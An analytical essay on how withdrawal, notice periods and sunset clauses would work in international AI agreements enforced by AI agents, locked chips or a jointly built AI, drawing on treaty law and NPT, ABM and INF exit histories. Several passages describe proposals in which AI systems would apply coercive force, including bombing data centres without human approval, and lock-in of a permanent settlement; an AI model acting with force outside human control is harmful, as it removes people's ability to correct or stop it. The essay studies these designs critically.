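# Withdrawal rights and sunset clauses for AI-enforced international agreements

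## What an AI-enforced agreement is and what it means to leave one

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties let a member leave after giving notice, and some end on a fixed date. These terms developed under a system in which governments carry out their own promises. For example, a government that has agreed to limit its missiles still owns the factories that make them and can restart production whether or not the treaty permits it.

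In recent years researchers have proposed agreements, mostly about controlling advanced AI, that software or computer chips would partly enforce. Such an agreement would have an *AI enforcer*, meaning an AI system, or hardware and AI together, that detects breaches and prevents or punishes them without a new decision by the parties. The last condition matters most. When inspectors report a violation and governments then debate the response, the governments are still the enforcers. An AI enforcer would follow instructions the parties had agreed beforehand, so a state that later changed its mind might have no means of leaving, even if the treaty allowed it to.

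### How states enforce treaties now

No world government enforces treaties. Researchers who study compliance therefore start by asking why governments keep agreements that can work against their short-term interests and that are, as Simmons puts it in a review of the field, "not likely to be centrally enforced". Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), as Thompson summarises it, assumes that states are selfish and finds that they often have reason to comply anyway. They fear that others will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity) or punish them (retaliation), and they need to look trustworthy to future partners (reputation).

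Punishment can take several forms. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about building treaty obligations into AI systems, mentions unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cutting diplomatic relations, and countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as imposing sanctions that violate a trade agreement. A more severe form is force, which the United Nations Security Council can authorise and any of its five permanent members can veto. Direct sanctions for breaking international law are rare in practice, according to *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, so the case for complying often depends on a rough guess about damage to a state's reputation.

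All of these pressures can give a government strong reasons to comply, but it can still choose not to. Proposals for AI agreements that rely on conventional tools have the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a scheme in which members share a list of countries subject to export controls on AI chips, and concludes that the scheme would be hard to make robust against a member that later decides to break it.

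The essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which its author calls speculative, traces arms races and wars partly to the lack of a trusted enforcer for agreements between countries. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state will punish whoever breaks them. Rival powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to do the same for them. A country that disarms alone therefore has to trust its neighbours not to exploit its weakness, and they can break their word once its weapons are gone.

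### Three forms AI enforcement could take

**States' own AI agents.** An AI agent is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and acts on them by itself. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their agents to obey orders except where an order would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provision, consider its plausible readings, and estimate how likely the action is to count as a breach. The agent would refuse if that likelihood exceeded an acceptable level, which the treaty might define. The article suggests that this could make some promises "nearly irrevocable", such as a leading AI state's promise to share the technology's future benefits. It also says that present-day agents are too brittle for this role.

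**Locked chips.** The restriction could instead be built into the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor, attached to each AI chip, that would block forbidden computations, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed the change. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), presents the device as a substitute for a trusted third party, since the major powers would struggle to find an institution they all trusted with such authority.

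**A jointly built AI with coercive power.** In the most far-reaching version, states would hand weapons to an AI system that they had trained together or held in joint custody, and it would apply a fixed set of rules indefinitely. *Freeing Thucydides* says this depends on whether AI systems can construct such a deal and whether people trust them. It argues that the trust need not be complete, because the deal only has to be better than the alternative, which might be a pre-emptive war or falling decisively behind within months. The author expects the parties to prefer giving up their military power permanently. That would be *lock-in*, in which an important feature of the future becomes very hard to change. The essay concedes that the settlement would serve the goals of whoever held power when it was made, even if those goals were bad.

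Some proposals fall on the border between these designs and ordinary enforcement. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the two countries would enforce the deal by placing American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese data centres in Canada. The American data centres would run only while encrypted "continue" messages arrived from China, and the Chinese data centres only while such messages arrived from the United States. If one side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

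That still requires a leader to give the order. Forethought doubts that one would, because the cheating side would be expected to retaliate in kind and both countries would lose most of their computing power. It suggests a possible remedy, which is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. The plan would then have an AI enforcer in the full sense, rather than depending on leaders on each side who may be too frightened to give the order.

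### The right to leave and the power to leave

A state has the legal right to leave an agreement when the treaty, or the general law of treaties, releases it from its obligations, and the physical power to leave when it can do what the treaty forbade. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. The right to leave belongs to the rules, but the power to leave depends largely on the mechanisms, so lawyers may write a right to leave into the treaty without engineers building the mechanisms to allow it.

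Under ordinary treaties, a state always has the power to stop complying, so a right to withdraw mainly affects the consequences of leaving. A state that withdraws lawfully gives the other parties no legal ground for countermeasures and harms its reputation less than one that simply stops complying.

Suppose a group of states agrees not to train AI models above a certain size, and the treaty allows any member to leave on twelve months' notice. One member gives notice and waits out the year. It is now legally free to train larger models, and if the treaty has no AI enforcer, it can start a large training run the next day.

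If the treaty works through each state's own agents, a member can probably also leave in practice, provided that it controls their configuration. It has to either instruct the agents to stop applying the treaty or replace them. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, giving members different obligations poses no great technical difficulty, as long as each state's agents have a clear record of which provisions apply to it. A member's practical ability to leave therefore stays fairly close to its legal right. The design constrains it more during the notice year, when a government that wanted to start prohibited activities before its withdrawal took effect would have to do so without its agents' help.

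Locked chips keep enforcing the old rules after the year ends, until enough of the other members sign new ones. The departing state has the right to leave but can't escape the rules in practice unless it has the industry to make chips without the lock. Aarne and Petrie expect such an exit to be gradual, which would give the other members time to react, and they point out that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

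The member is in the worst position if it has handed its weapons to a jointly built AI. Whether it can leave then depends on how the builders designed the system to respond to a notice of withdrawal. If they designed it to honour the notice, the member can leave, though perhaps without its former means of defence. Otherwise, it has a formal right to withdraw that nobody can enforce.

A state could also have the power to leave without the right. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a flaw in the chips and frees its own hardware from the restrictions at scale. If changes to the rules needed that state's signature, it could refuse to sign and so keep everyone else under the old restrictions. A state that had given proper notice might then remain bound while it waited for signatures.

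### Withdrawal, expiry, escape and amendment

*Withdrawal* is one state's lawful departure from a treaty that may continue among the rest. The *notice period* is the time between a state's announcement of withdrawal and when it takes effect. Many arms control treaties include a *supreme-interests clause*, which allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example. A *survival clause* keeps some obligations in force after a party has left, such as a duty to keep certain materials under inspection.

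Expiry releases all the members together. A *sunset clause* ends an agreement, or part of it, on a set date unless the parties renew it. A *relaxation condition* loosens or ends the restrictions once a test is met, rather than on a set date. In an AI agreement, the test might require proof that developers can build more capable systems safely.

An *escape clause* lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. An amendment changes the obligations while all parties remain in the agreement. In the locked-chip design, a change to the rules is in effect an amendment, with cryptographic signatures in place of ratification. If only some members accept an amendment, different states can be bound by different versions of the same treaty.

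These distinctions matter more with an AI enforcer than with a human institution, because the designers must decide in advance what the system will accept as proof that an obligation has ended. A fixed sunset needs a reliable clock and a way to register a renewal. Withdrawal under a supreme-interests clause needs a rule about whether the state's own declaration is enough proof. An escape clause needs a way to restore the restriction afterwards. *Treaty-Following AI* includes withdrawal clauses and fixed durations among the normal contents of a treaty, but leaves open when and how a treaty for AI agents should allow withdrawal.

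### The questions, and the lack of direct evidence

An AI-enforced agreement may not survive a member's withdrawal because of *unravelling*, a chain of exits in which each departure gives another member reason to leave. Much depends on *breakout time*, the time a state needs, once free of its obligations, to gain the capability the agreement forbids. If breakout takes years, the remaining members can wait and see, but it may take far less. In the AI 2040 plan, progress in AI software pauses around 2030 while the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought, using the AI Futures Project's own estimates, calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, a runaway process of AI improving AI would go about 25 times faster than without the extra computing power. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

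When a state is leaving, the enforcer might apply every restriction until the last day of notice, demand the return of equipment, or cut the state off from shared technology. Choices like these set the *exit cost*, which is everything a state loses by leaving, including penalties, lost benefits and surrendered equipment. A high exit cost discourages opportunistic departures, but it can also trap a state that has good reasons to leave.

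States may be unwilling to join an agreement that they cannot leave. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of being bound by the rules after a rival had escaped them could make locked-chip agreements unacceptable to many key states, and an agreement would do little good without those states.

As of December 2026, no AI-enforced treaty exists. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official wording, which commits them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a communication channel for incidents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two presidents agreed in November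 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how that would work. If that understanding lasts, it counts against any plan to put weapons under an AI's control.

The proposals still rely heavily on people. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include chips that need a renewable licence to run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an earlier report's conclusion that chip-based controls are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy.

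The evidence on all three questions is therefore indirect. Treaty texts, past withdrawals and statistical studies show how states use the right to leave when they also have the power to leave. Formal models and laboratory experiments can remove that power, but the models simplify states and the experiments use volunteers playing for modest sums. Draft agreements and chip designs record what their authors intend, but no government has yet tested them in a crisis. Every state that has stayed in a treaty could have left, so its staying is some evidence of what it wanted. Staying would be much weaker evidence if a state's own chips prevented it from leaving, and more historical data of the same kind would not remove this limit.

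## What treaty law and treaty texts say about leaving

A treaty's exit terms usually appear near the end of the text. If a treaty has none, general rules apply. These come mainly from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states adopted in 1969 to govern how they make, interpret and end treaties. Thirteen of its articles deal with ending or leaving a treaty, according to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012). An AI-enforced agreement between states would be a treaty, so the same rules would apply to it.

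### The default rules

Under Article 54, a state can leave by following the treaty's own exit terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Unanimous consent can therefore end even a treaty that its negotiators meant to last forever. If engineers built an AI enforcer with no way to register that consent, it could keep enforcing a treaty after the parties had legally ended it.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit terms unless it can show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that can show either must give at least twelve months' notice. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 44 also requires it to leave the whole treaty, so a member of an AI agreement could not drop a limit on training runs and keep its access to shared technology.

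Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because departures reduce its membership below the number that first brought it into force. If members kept leaving, the last ones could still owe each other obligations under an agreement that no longer restrained the states they were worried about, until they too withdrew.

A state may also be able to leave a treaty because another party has materially breached it. Article 60 defines a material breach as a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, or a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow. If there are only two parties, the injured one may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, termination requires all the parties except the one at fault to agree. A party acting alone can only suspend obligations. It can do so towards the offender if the breach specially affected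 it, or towards everyone if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes the position of all.

An agreement to cap AI training would probably be a treaty of that kind, since one member's secret project could endanger all the others. If so, each innocent member could lawfully suspend its own obligations once another member cheated, and an enforcer that kept applying the cap to them would deny them a legal remedy. The drafters could avoid this conflict by including rules on breach in the treaty, which would take precedence over Article 60.

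A change of circumstances is a much narrower ground for leaving. Under Article 62, the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a member of an AI agreement might meet the test if a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

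This is doubtful because the change must be one that nobody foresaw. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a legal note on an energy treaty, cites a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Hungary tried in 1992 to end a 1977 agreement on the dams, but the International Court of Justice did not accept that advances in environmental knowledge since 1977 had been "completely unforeseen". States would negotiate an AI agreement expecting the technology to change quickly, and researchers have already published the scenario of an outsider catching up, so a departing state would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen.

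Article 65 sets the procedure for a state that relies on breach, changed circumstances or another ground in the Convention. The state must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why. They have at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, the state may go ahead. If one does, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach a settlement within twelve months, any of them can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, but the conciliators' report is not binding. The Convention has no rule for what happens if conciliation fails.

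Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from performing the treaty any further but does not affect the rights, obligations and legal situations that the treaty had already created. A state therefore remains responsible after leaving for any breaches it committed as a member. The parties can agree on different consequences, which is the legal basis for survival clauses.

### Treaties that no one may leave

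Some existing treaties have no exit provision. Finke's example is the United Nations Charter, which contains no terms for ending it. A member could still argue, along the lines of Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that the founders intended to permit withdrawal.

In August 1997 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which commits states to protect rights such as free speech and a fair trial. No state had done so since the covenant came into force in 1976, according to Evatt's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*. The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the covenant, concluded in *General Comment 26 (61)* that international law does not permit a member to withdraw from it.

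The committee applied the Article 56 test, looking first at the parties' intentions. It noted that the drafters had let states withdraw their acceptance of one complaints procedure under the covenant, and withdraw from an optional protocol negotiated at the same time. A convention against racial discrimination, adopted a year earlier, also had an exit clause. The committee inferred that the drafters had left one out of the covenant on purpose. It then considered the nature of the treaty, and reasoned that the covenant codifies universal rights and so lacks the temporary character of treaties that imply a right to leave. It added that the rights belong to the people living in a territory, and that no later government can take them away.

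Parts of this reasoning could prevent a state from leaving an AI agreement whose drafters forgot to mention withdrawal. Supreme-interests clauses are so common in arms control treaties that a tribunal might treat the lack of one as deliberate. The state could reply that they are common because limits on weapons, by their nature, imply a right to leave. Article 56 allows both arguments, but drafters could settle the question with one sentence stating whether parties may withdraw.

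About 140 states had joined the covenant when Evatt wrote, so many governments have accepted an obligation they cannot lawfully leave. But most of them joined before the committee announced its view and may have given little thought to leaving. They could also still disregard the covenant, so this is weak evidence about AI enforcement.

### How a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly all the members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, has a supreme-interests clause. The text of Article X(1), in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, sets out a short sequence:

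1. The state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The events must relate to the subject matter of the treaty, so a banking crisis would presumably not count. They must also have done the damage already, since the wording is "have jeopardized".
2. It writes a statement of the events that it regards as having had this effect.
3. It gives notice, including the statement, to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council.
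4. It waits three months, during which it must continue to comply. After that the treaty no longer binds it.

Article X(1) imposes no other conditions. The state does not have to prove that the events took place, and neither the other parties nor the Security Council has to approve. The article also does not require the state to return nuclear material or equipment it acquired as a member, and it has no survival clause.

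### Who judges a state's supreme interests

States disagree about whether a departing member's own judgement is final. Much of the wording favours the departing state. The phrases "if it decides" and "it regards" refer to that state's opinion, and it holds the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". By contrast, the Vienna Convention's test for changed circumstances requires the change to radically transform the obligations, whatever the departing state believes. The Convention's objection procedure applies to grounds that a state invokes "under the provisions of the present Convention", which suggests that a state using a treaty's own exit clause need not wait for anyone to settle an objection.

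On the other side, if any reason were good enough, there would be little purpose in Article X(1) requiring that the events be extraordinary and connected with the treaty's subject, or that the state describe them to the Security Council. Article 26 of the Convention also requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and a state that invented an emergency would violate that duty. On this view, other states may examine whether the events happened, whether they concern nuclear weapons and whether the state sincerely believes what it has written, but they may not replace its view of its own interests with theirs. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports a senior security official's suggestion that Iran could leave for that reason. If it did, the argument might depend on whether the attacks had hit nuclear sites or other targets, such as ports.

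Limited review seems the better reading because it gives every phrase in the clause a meaning. Its practical effect is limited, however, because the NPT names no body to carry out the review. The Security Council can respond to a withdrawal it considers dangerous, but its power to do so comes from the UN Charter and does not depend on whether the withdrawal was lawful. Finke notes that many NPT members still do not recognise the withdrawal North Korea announced in 2003.

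### How exit clauses differ

Other treaties vary the NPT's terms. According to Christol's *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (2002), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, also had a supreme-interests clause but required six months' notice. The exit article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, posted on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires notice to more bodies. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), or nuclear ban treaty, has a longer notice period and a special rule for states at war.

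The Paris Agreement on climate change (summarised by Finke) and the *Energy Charter Treaty (ECT)*, which protects foreign investors in energy, let a state leave without giving a reason, but it must wait some years before it can give notice. As in the nuclear ban treaty, the notice goes to a depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records.

| Treaty and article | Earliest notice | Reason the state must give | Who receives notice | Wait before release | Duties the clause preserves |
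|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Art. X(1) | Any time | Extraordinary events jeopardising supreme interests | All other parties; UN Security Council | 3 months | None |
| ABM Treaty, Art. XV | Any time | Same | The other party | 6 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. XVI | Any time | Same | All other parties; Executive Council; depositary; UN Security Council | 90 days | Duties under other international law, particularly the 1925 Geneva Protocol |
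| Nuclear ban treaty, Art. 17 | Any time | Same | Depositary | 12 months from receipt, or longer if the state is then in an armed conflict | None |
| Paris Agreement, Art. 28 | After 3 years | None | Depositary | 1 year | None |
| Energy Charter Treaty, Art. 47 | After 5 years | None | Depositary | 1 year from receipt, or a later date named in the notice | Protection of existing investments for 20 years |

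A state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would regain the right to make chemical weapons, as far as that treaty was concerned, but it would still be bound by its separate promise under the Geneva Protocol not to use them in war. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, leaving any treaty does not release a state from duties it also has under other international law. If an AI enforcer were also programmed with duties from other agreements, it could therefore wrongly release a departing state from those duties by ending all of them at once.

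Under the nuclear ban treaty, a state that is party to an armed conflict when its twelve-month withdrawal notice expires remains bound until it is no longer party to the conflict. This stops a government from leaving to arm itself in the middle of a war, but it also binds a state that has been attacked, when it may have most reason to leave. If an AI enforcer applied the rule, a rival could start a small conflict just before a state's withdrawal took effect and keep that state under the restrictions for as long as the fighting lasted.

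The Energy Charter Treaty binds states the longest after they leave. For 20 years after a state's withdrawal takes effect, it still protects investments that foreign investors had already made there, and investments that the state's own investors had made in other member countries. Lawyers often call this kind of survival clause a sunset clause, which is confusing because it prolongs obligations. *Energy Charter Treaty Reform*, in which the campaign group ClientEarth argues for leaving the treaty, reports that 85% of investment agreements with a survival clause set a shorter period, and most set ten years or less.

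Italy withdrew in 2016, and by mid-2021 ClientEarth had counted at least seven arbitration claims that relied on the clause, for more than $400 million in total. Investors can bring such claims without their own government's help, so the clause is one of the closer precedents for enforcement that continues after a state leaves a treaty. But arbitrators can only order a state to pay, while a locked chip could keep blocking the forbidden computation.

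### What an automatic enforcer could check

Clauses that let a state withdraw by giving notice without reasons, like those in the Paris Agreement and the Energy Charter Treaty, would be the easiest to automate. The enforcer would need to check when the treaty took effect for the state, when the depositary received the notice and how much time had passed. It would also need a way to stop the countdown, because Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect.

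Under Article 67, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister normally signs a notice of withdrawal, and other parties may ask anyone else who signs for proof of authority. A cryptographic signature would show only that the sender had the right key, so after a coup or a disputed election, somebody would still have to decide whether the sender was the lawful government.

**Supreme-interests clauses.** An enforcer could confirm that each recipient had received the notice, that a statement was attached and that the notice period had passed. Dates would be slightly harder to settle under the NPT, because notices to more than a hundred governments could arrive on different days and Article X(1) has no rule about which arrival starts the notice period. The nuclear ban treaty avoids this problem by counting from the day the depositary receives the notice.

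Whether the events were extraordinary and whether they related to the treaty are matters of judgement. A capable AI system could read the statement and decide both questions, but the parties would then be leaving it to settle the dispute over self-judging clauses. If they programmed it to accept any statement in proper form, they would be taking the departing state's side in that dispute. If they had it weigh the reasons, it might keep a government bound to the treaty even though that government sincerely believed its country was in danger.

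**Wartime rules.** The date on which notice expires is easy to check, but it may be hard to tell whether a state is then party to an armed conflict, because cyberattacks, proxy forces and broken ceasefires make the answer uncertain. The drafters could name a body to decide and have the enforcer check only for its signed ruling. If that body were the Security Council, a veto could block the ruling, so the drafters would also have to specify what the enforcer should do if there is no ruling.

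A survival clause keeps some treaty obligations in force for a set period after a state withdraws. Tracking that period is simple, but establishing what the clause covers is harder. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause, for example, protects only investments that existed on the day the withdrawal took effect. A similar clause for AI chips would need an inventory from the exit date. The enforcer could compile most of it from chips that transmit an identifier, but would miss any chips the state had hidden.

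**Breach and changed circumstances.** Monitoring equipment might detect that a training run had exceeded the cap, and software could check whether all the other parties had voted to terminate. Neither could establish that the broken provision was essential to the treaty's purpose or that a change had radically transformed the remaining obligations. If a treaty had no exit terms, an enforcer could time the twelve months' notice only after someone had decided that a right to leave existed.

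Governments can leave a disagreement about a withdrawal unresolved for decades, as they have with North Korea's. An AI enforcer would have to lift the restrictions or keep applying them on the day the notice period ended, even if the parties still disagreed.

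## What happened when states left treaties or refused to be bound

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to join a system for controlling atomic energy that would have barred the great powers from vetoing punishment for violations. North Korea announced in 2003 that it had left the NPT. Iran has threatened to leave it since the war of 2026 but is still a member. The United States left one missile treaty with Russia in 2002 and another in 2019. Five European states left the ban on landmines between December 2025 and February 2026.

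These cases show how governments use notice periods, and that a treaty can stay in force after a state leaves. They can't show how often exits destroy treaties, because they are famous for the trouble they caused. Historians seldom study exits that changed little, and governments that consider leaving but stay seldom publish their discussions.

### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, apparently because the Soviet Union would supply two reactors only to a member, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). Article X(1) required it to give three months' notice before leaving.

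North Korea waited until 1992 to sign the inspection agreement that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found signs of undeclared plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea refused them access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and refused again when the agency invoked a special inspection procedure in February 1993. On 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty.

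North Korea's notice cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the inspectors' alleged bias. Bunn and Timerbaev, an American and a Russian who had helped negotiate the treaty, find both reasons inadequate in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). They point out that the two allies had held many such exercises and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991.

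On 11 June 1993, one day before the notice would have expired, North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal after talks with the United States. A later North Korean statement, published by the IAEA, described this as a provisional step that depended on the talks continuing. In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. That December North Korea cut the inspectors' seals, disabled their cameras and ordered them out of the country.

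On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It also gave new reasons, including President Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil" and the threat of an American pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev object that a state relying on its old notice must also rely on the reasons in that notice.

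North Korea's exit may have been valid despite the missing notice. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, reads the three months' notice as a promise, so a state that breaks it might owe compensation to anyone harmed but could still have left. Governments never settled the question. North Korea dates its exit to 11 January 2003. According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, the generally held date is 10 April, three months after the announcement. Japan held that April that North Korea was still bound by the treaty because it had not followed the proper procedure, as reported in VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003).

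The Security Council did little about either of North Korea's withdrawal notices. In 1993 China would not agree to an order that North Korea stay in the treaty, and the Council only called on the country to admit inspectors. In 2003 China and Russia blocked a statement that the United States wanted, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. After consultations on 9 April, Council members expressed "concern". The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

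The International Peace Institute suggests several reasons why states were reluctant to recognise North Korea's exit. If North Korea came back, it would be convenient if its withdrawal had never been official. Recognising the exit would also have forced other states either to accept it, which might encourage imitators, or to punish North Korea for using a right the treaty gave it. At the 2005 conference to review the treaty, the chair dealt with the problem by keeping North Korea's nameplate to one side.

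The NPT survived, and no state except North Korea has withdrawn. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the treaty's membership at 191, which conventionally includes North Korea. CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that North Korea's UN envoy repeated in May 2026 that the treaty did not bind the country. It adds that North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and probably has dozens of warheads.

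The suspended notice is the most instructive part for an AI-enforced agreement. If a state can stop the notice period on its last day and resume it ten years later, it can then leave with one day's notice, and the other members lose the warning that the clause was meant to give them. Drafters could prevent this by requiring a state that halts its withdrawal to begin a full new notice period if it later decides to leave.

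North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice also brought the United States to the negotiating table, and the talks eventually led North Korea to stop producing plutonium for eight years. A notice period can therefore give the other members time to persuade a state to stay. They would have less reason to make concessions, even to a state with a fair complaint, if its chips would stay locked after it announced its withdrawal.

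### Iran's threat to leave the NPT

Iran could use the same clause as North Korea, arguably with better reason. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At the treaty's review conference that spring, Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed nuclear facilities under international inspection. Such attacks are much closer to the treaty's subject matter than a routine military exercise.

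On 18 June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, but their 60-day deadline for a final agreement passed in August. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT. He added that Iran still observed the late supreme leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons.

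The next day members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported. But on 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran was still a party and had made no decision, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

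Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, offered one explanation for the delay in Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He said that senior officials had given instructions not to leave the treaty, and that even announcing or debating an exit could harm the country further. He thought Iran should withdraw only if it already had a nuclear weapon.

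His reasoning shows a weakness in notice periods. A state that announces its exit before it has the forbidden weapon gives its enemies time to attack, so it has a reason to build the weapon secretly while still a member. An AI enforcer that reliably blocked secret work would leave a state that feared attack with only the dangerous option of announcing its exit and waiting.

Other states have so far responded mainly by arguing about Iran's conduct. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted the conference's final document declare that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the two before it had. Its failure did not change any member's legal obligations.

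Iran's continued membership is some evidence that a state can see a treaty as useless for its protection and still believe that leaving would do it too much harm. But most of these statements reached the public through Iranian, Russian or Chinese state media during a negotiation, when officials had an interest in continuing to threaten to leave without doing so.

### The United States and the ABM Treaty

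The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, had no end date, but its supreme-interests clause let either side leave on six months' notice.

On 13 December 2001 the United States notified Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, all former Soviet republics, that it was withdrawing from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (U.S. State Department, *Text of Diplomatic Notes Sent to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the Ukraine*, 2001). Bush said that the treaty hindered the development of defences against "future terrorist or rogue state missile attacks" (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2001). He did not accuse Russia of breaking it. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Bush, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2002).

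Russia's response was mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) accepted that the treaty gave the United States a right to leave. He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had missiles that could get through missile defences. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) reports that there was little protest anywhere when the withdrawal took effect.

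The ABM Treaty ended when the United States left, because it had only two parties. Within a day Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never come into force, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). Cooperation did not stop altogether, because three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a new treaty to cut deployed warheads. But in March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

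Russia could stay calm partly because the United States needed years to build a significant missile defense. It installed its first long-range interceptors in 2004, and only a few of them. The members of an AI agreement might not have that much time.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Article XV contained a supreme-interests clause that allowed withdrawal with six months' notice.

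The United States left because it believed that Russia was cheating. It first accused Russia publicly in July 2014 and later identified the missile in question as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just below the range the treaty banned, and accused the United States of breaching the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. President Trump also complained in 2018 that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the treaty barred the United States from building.

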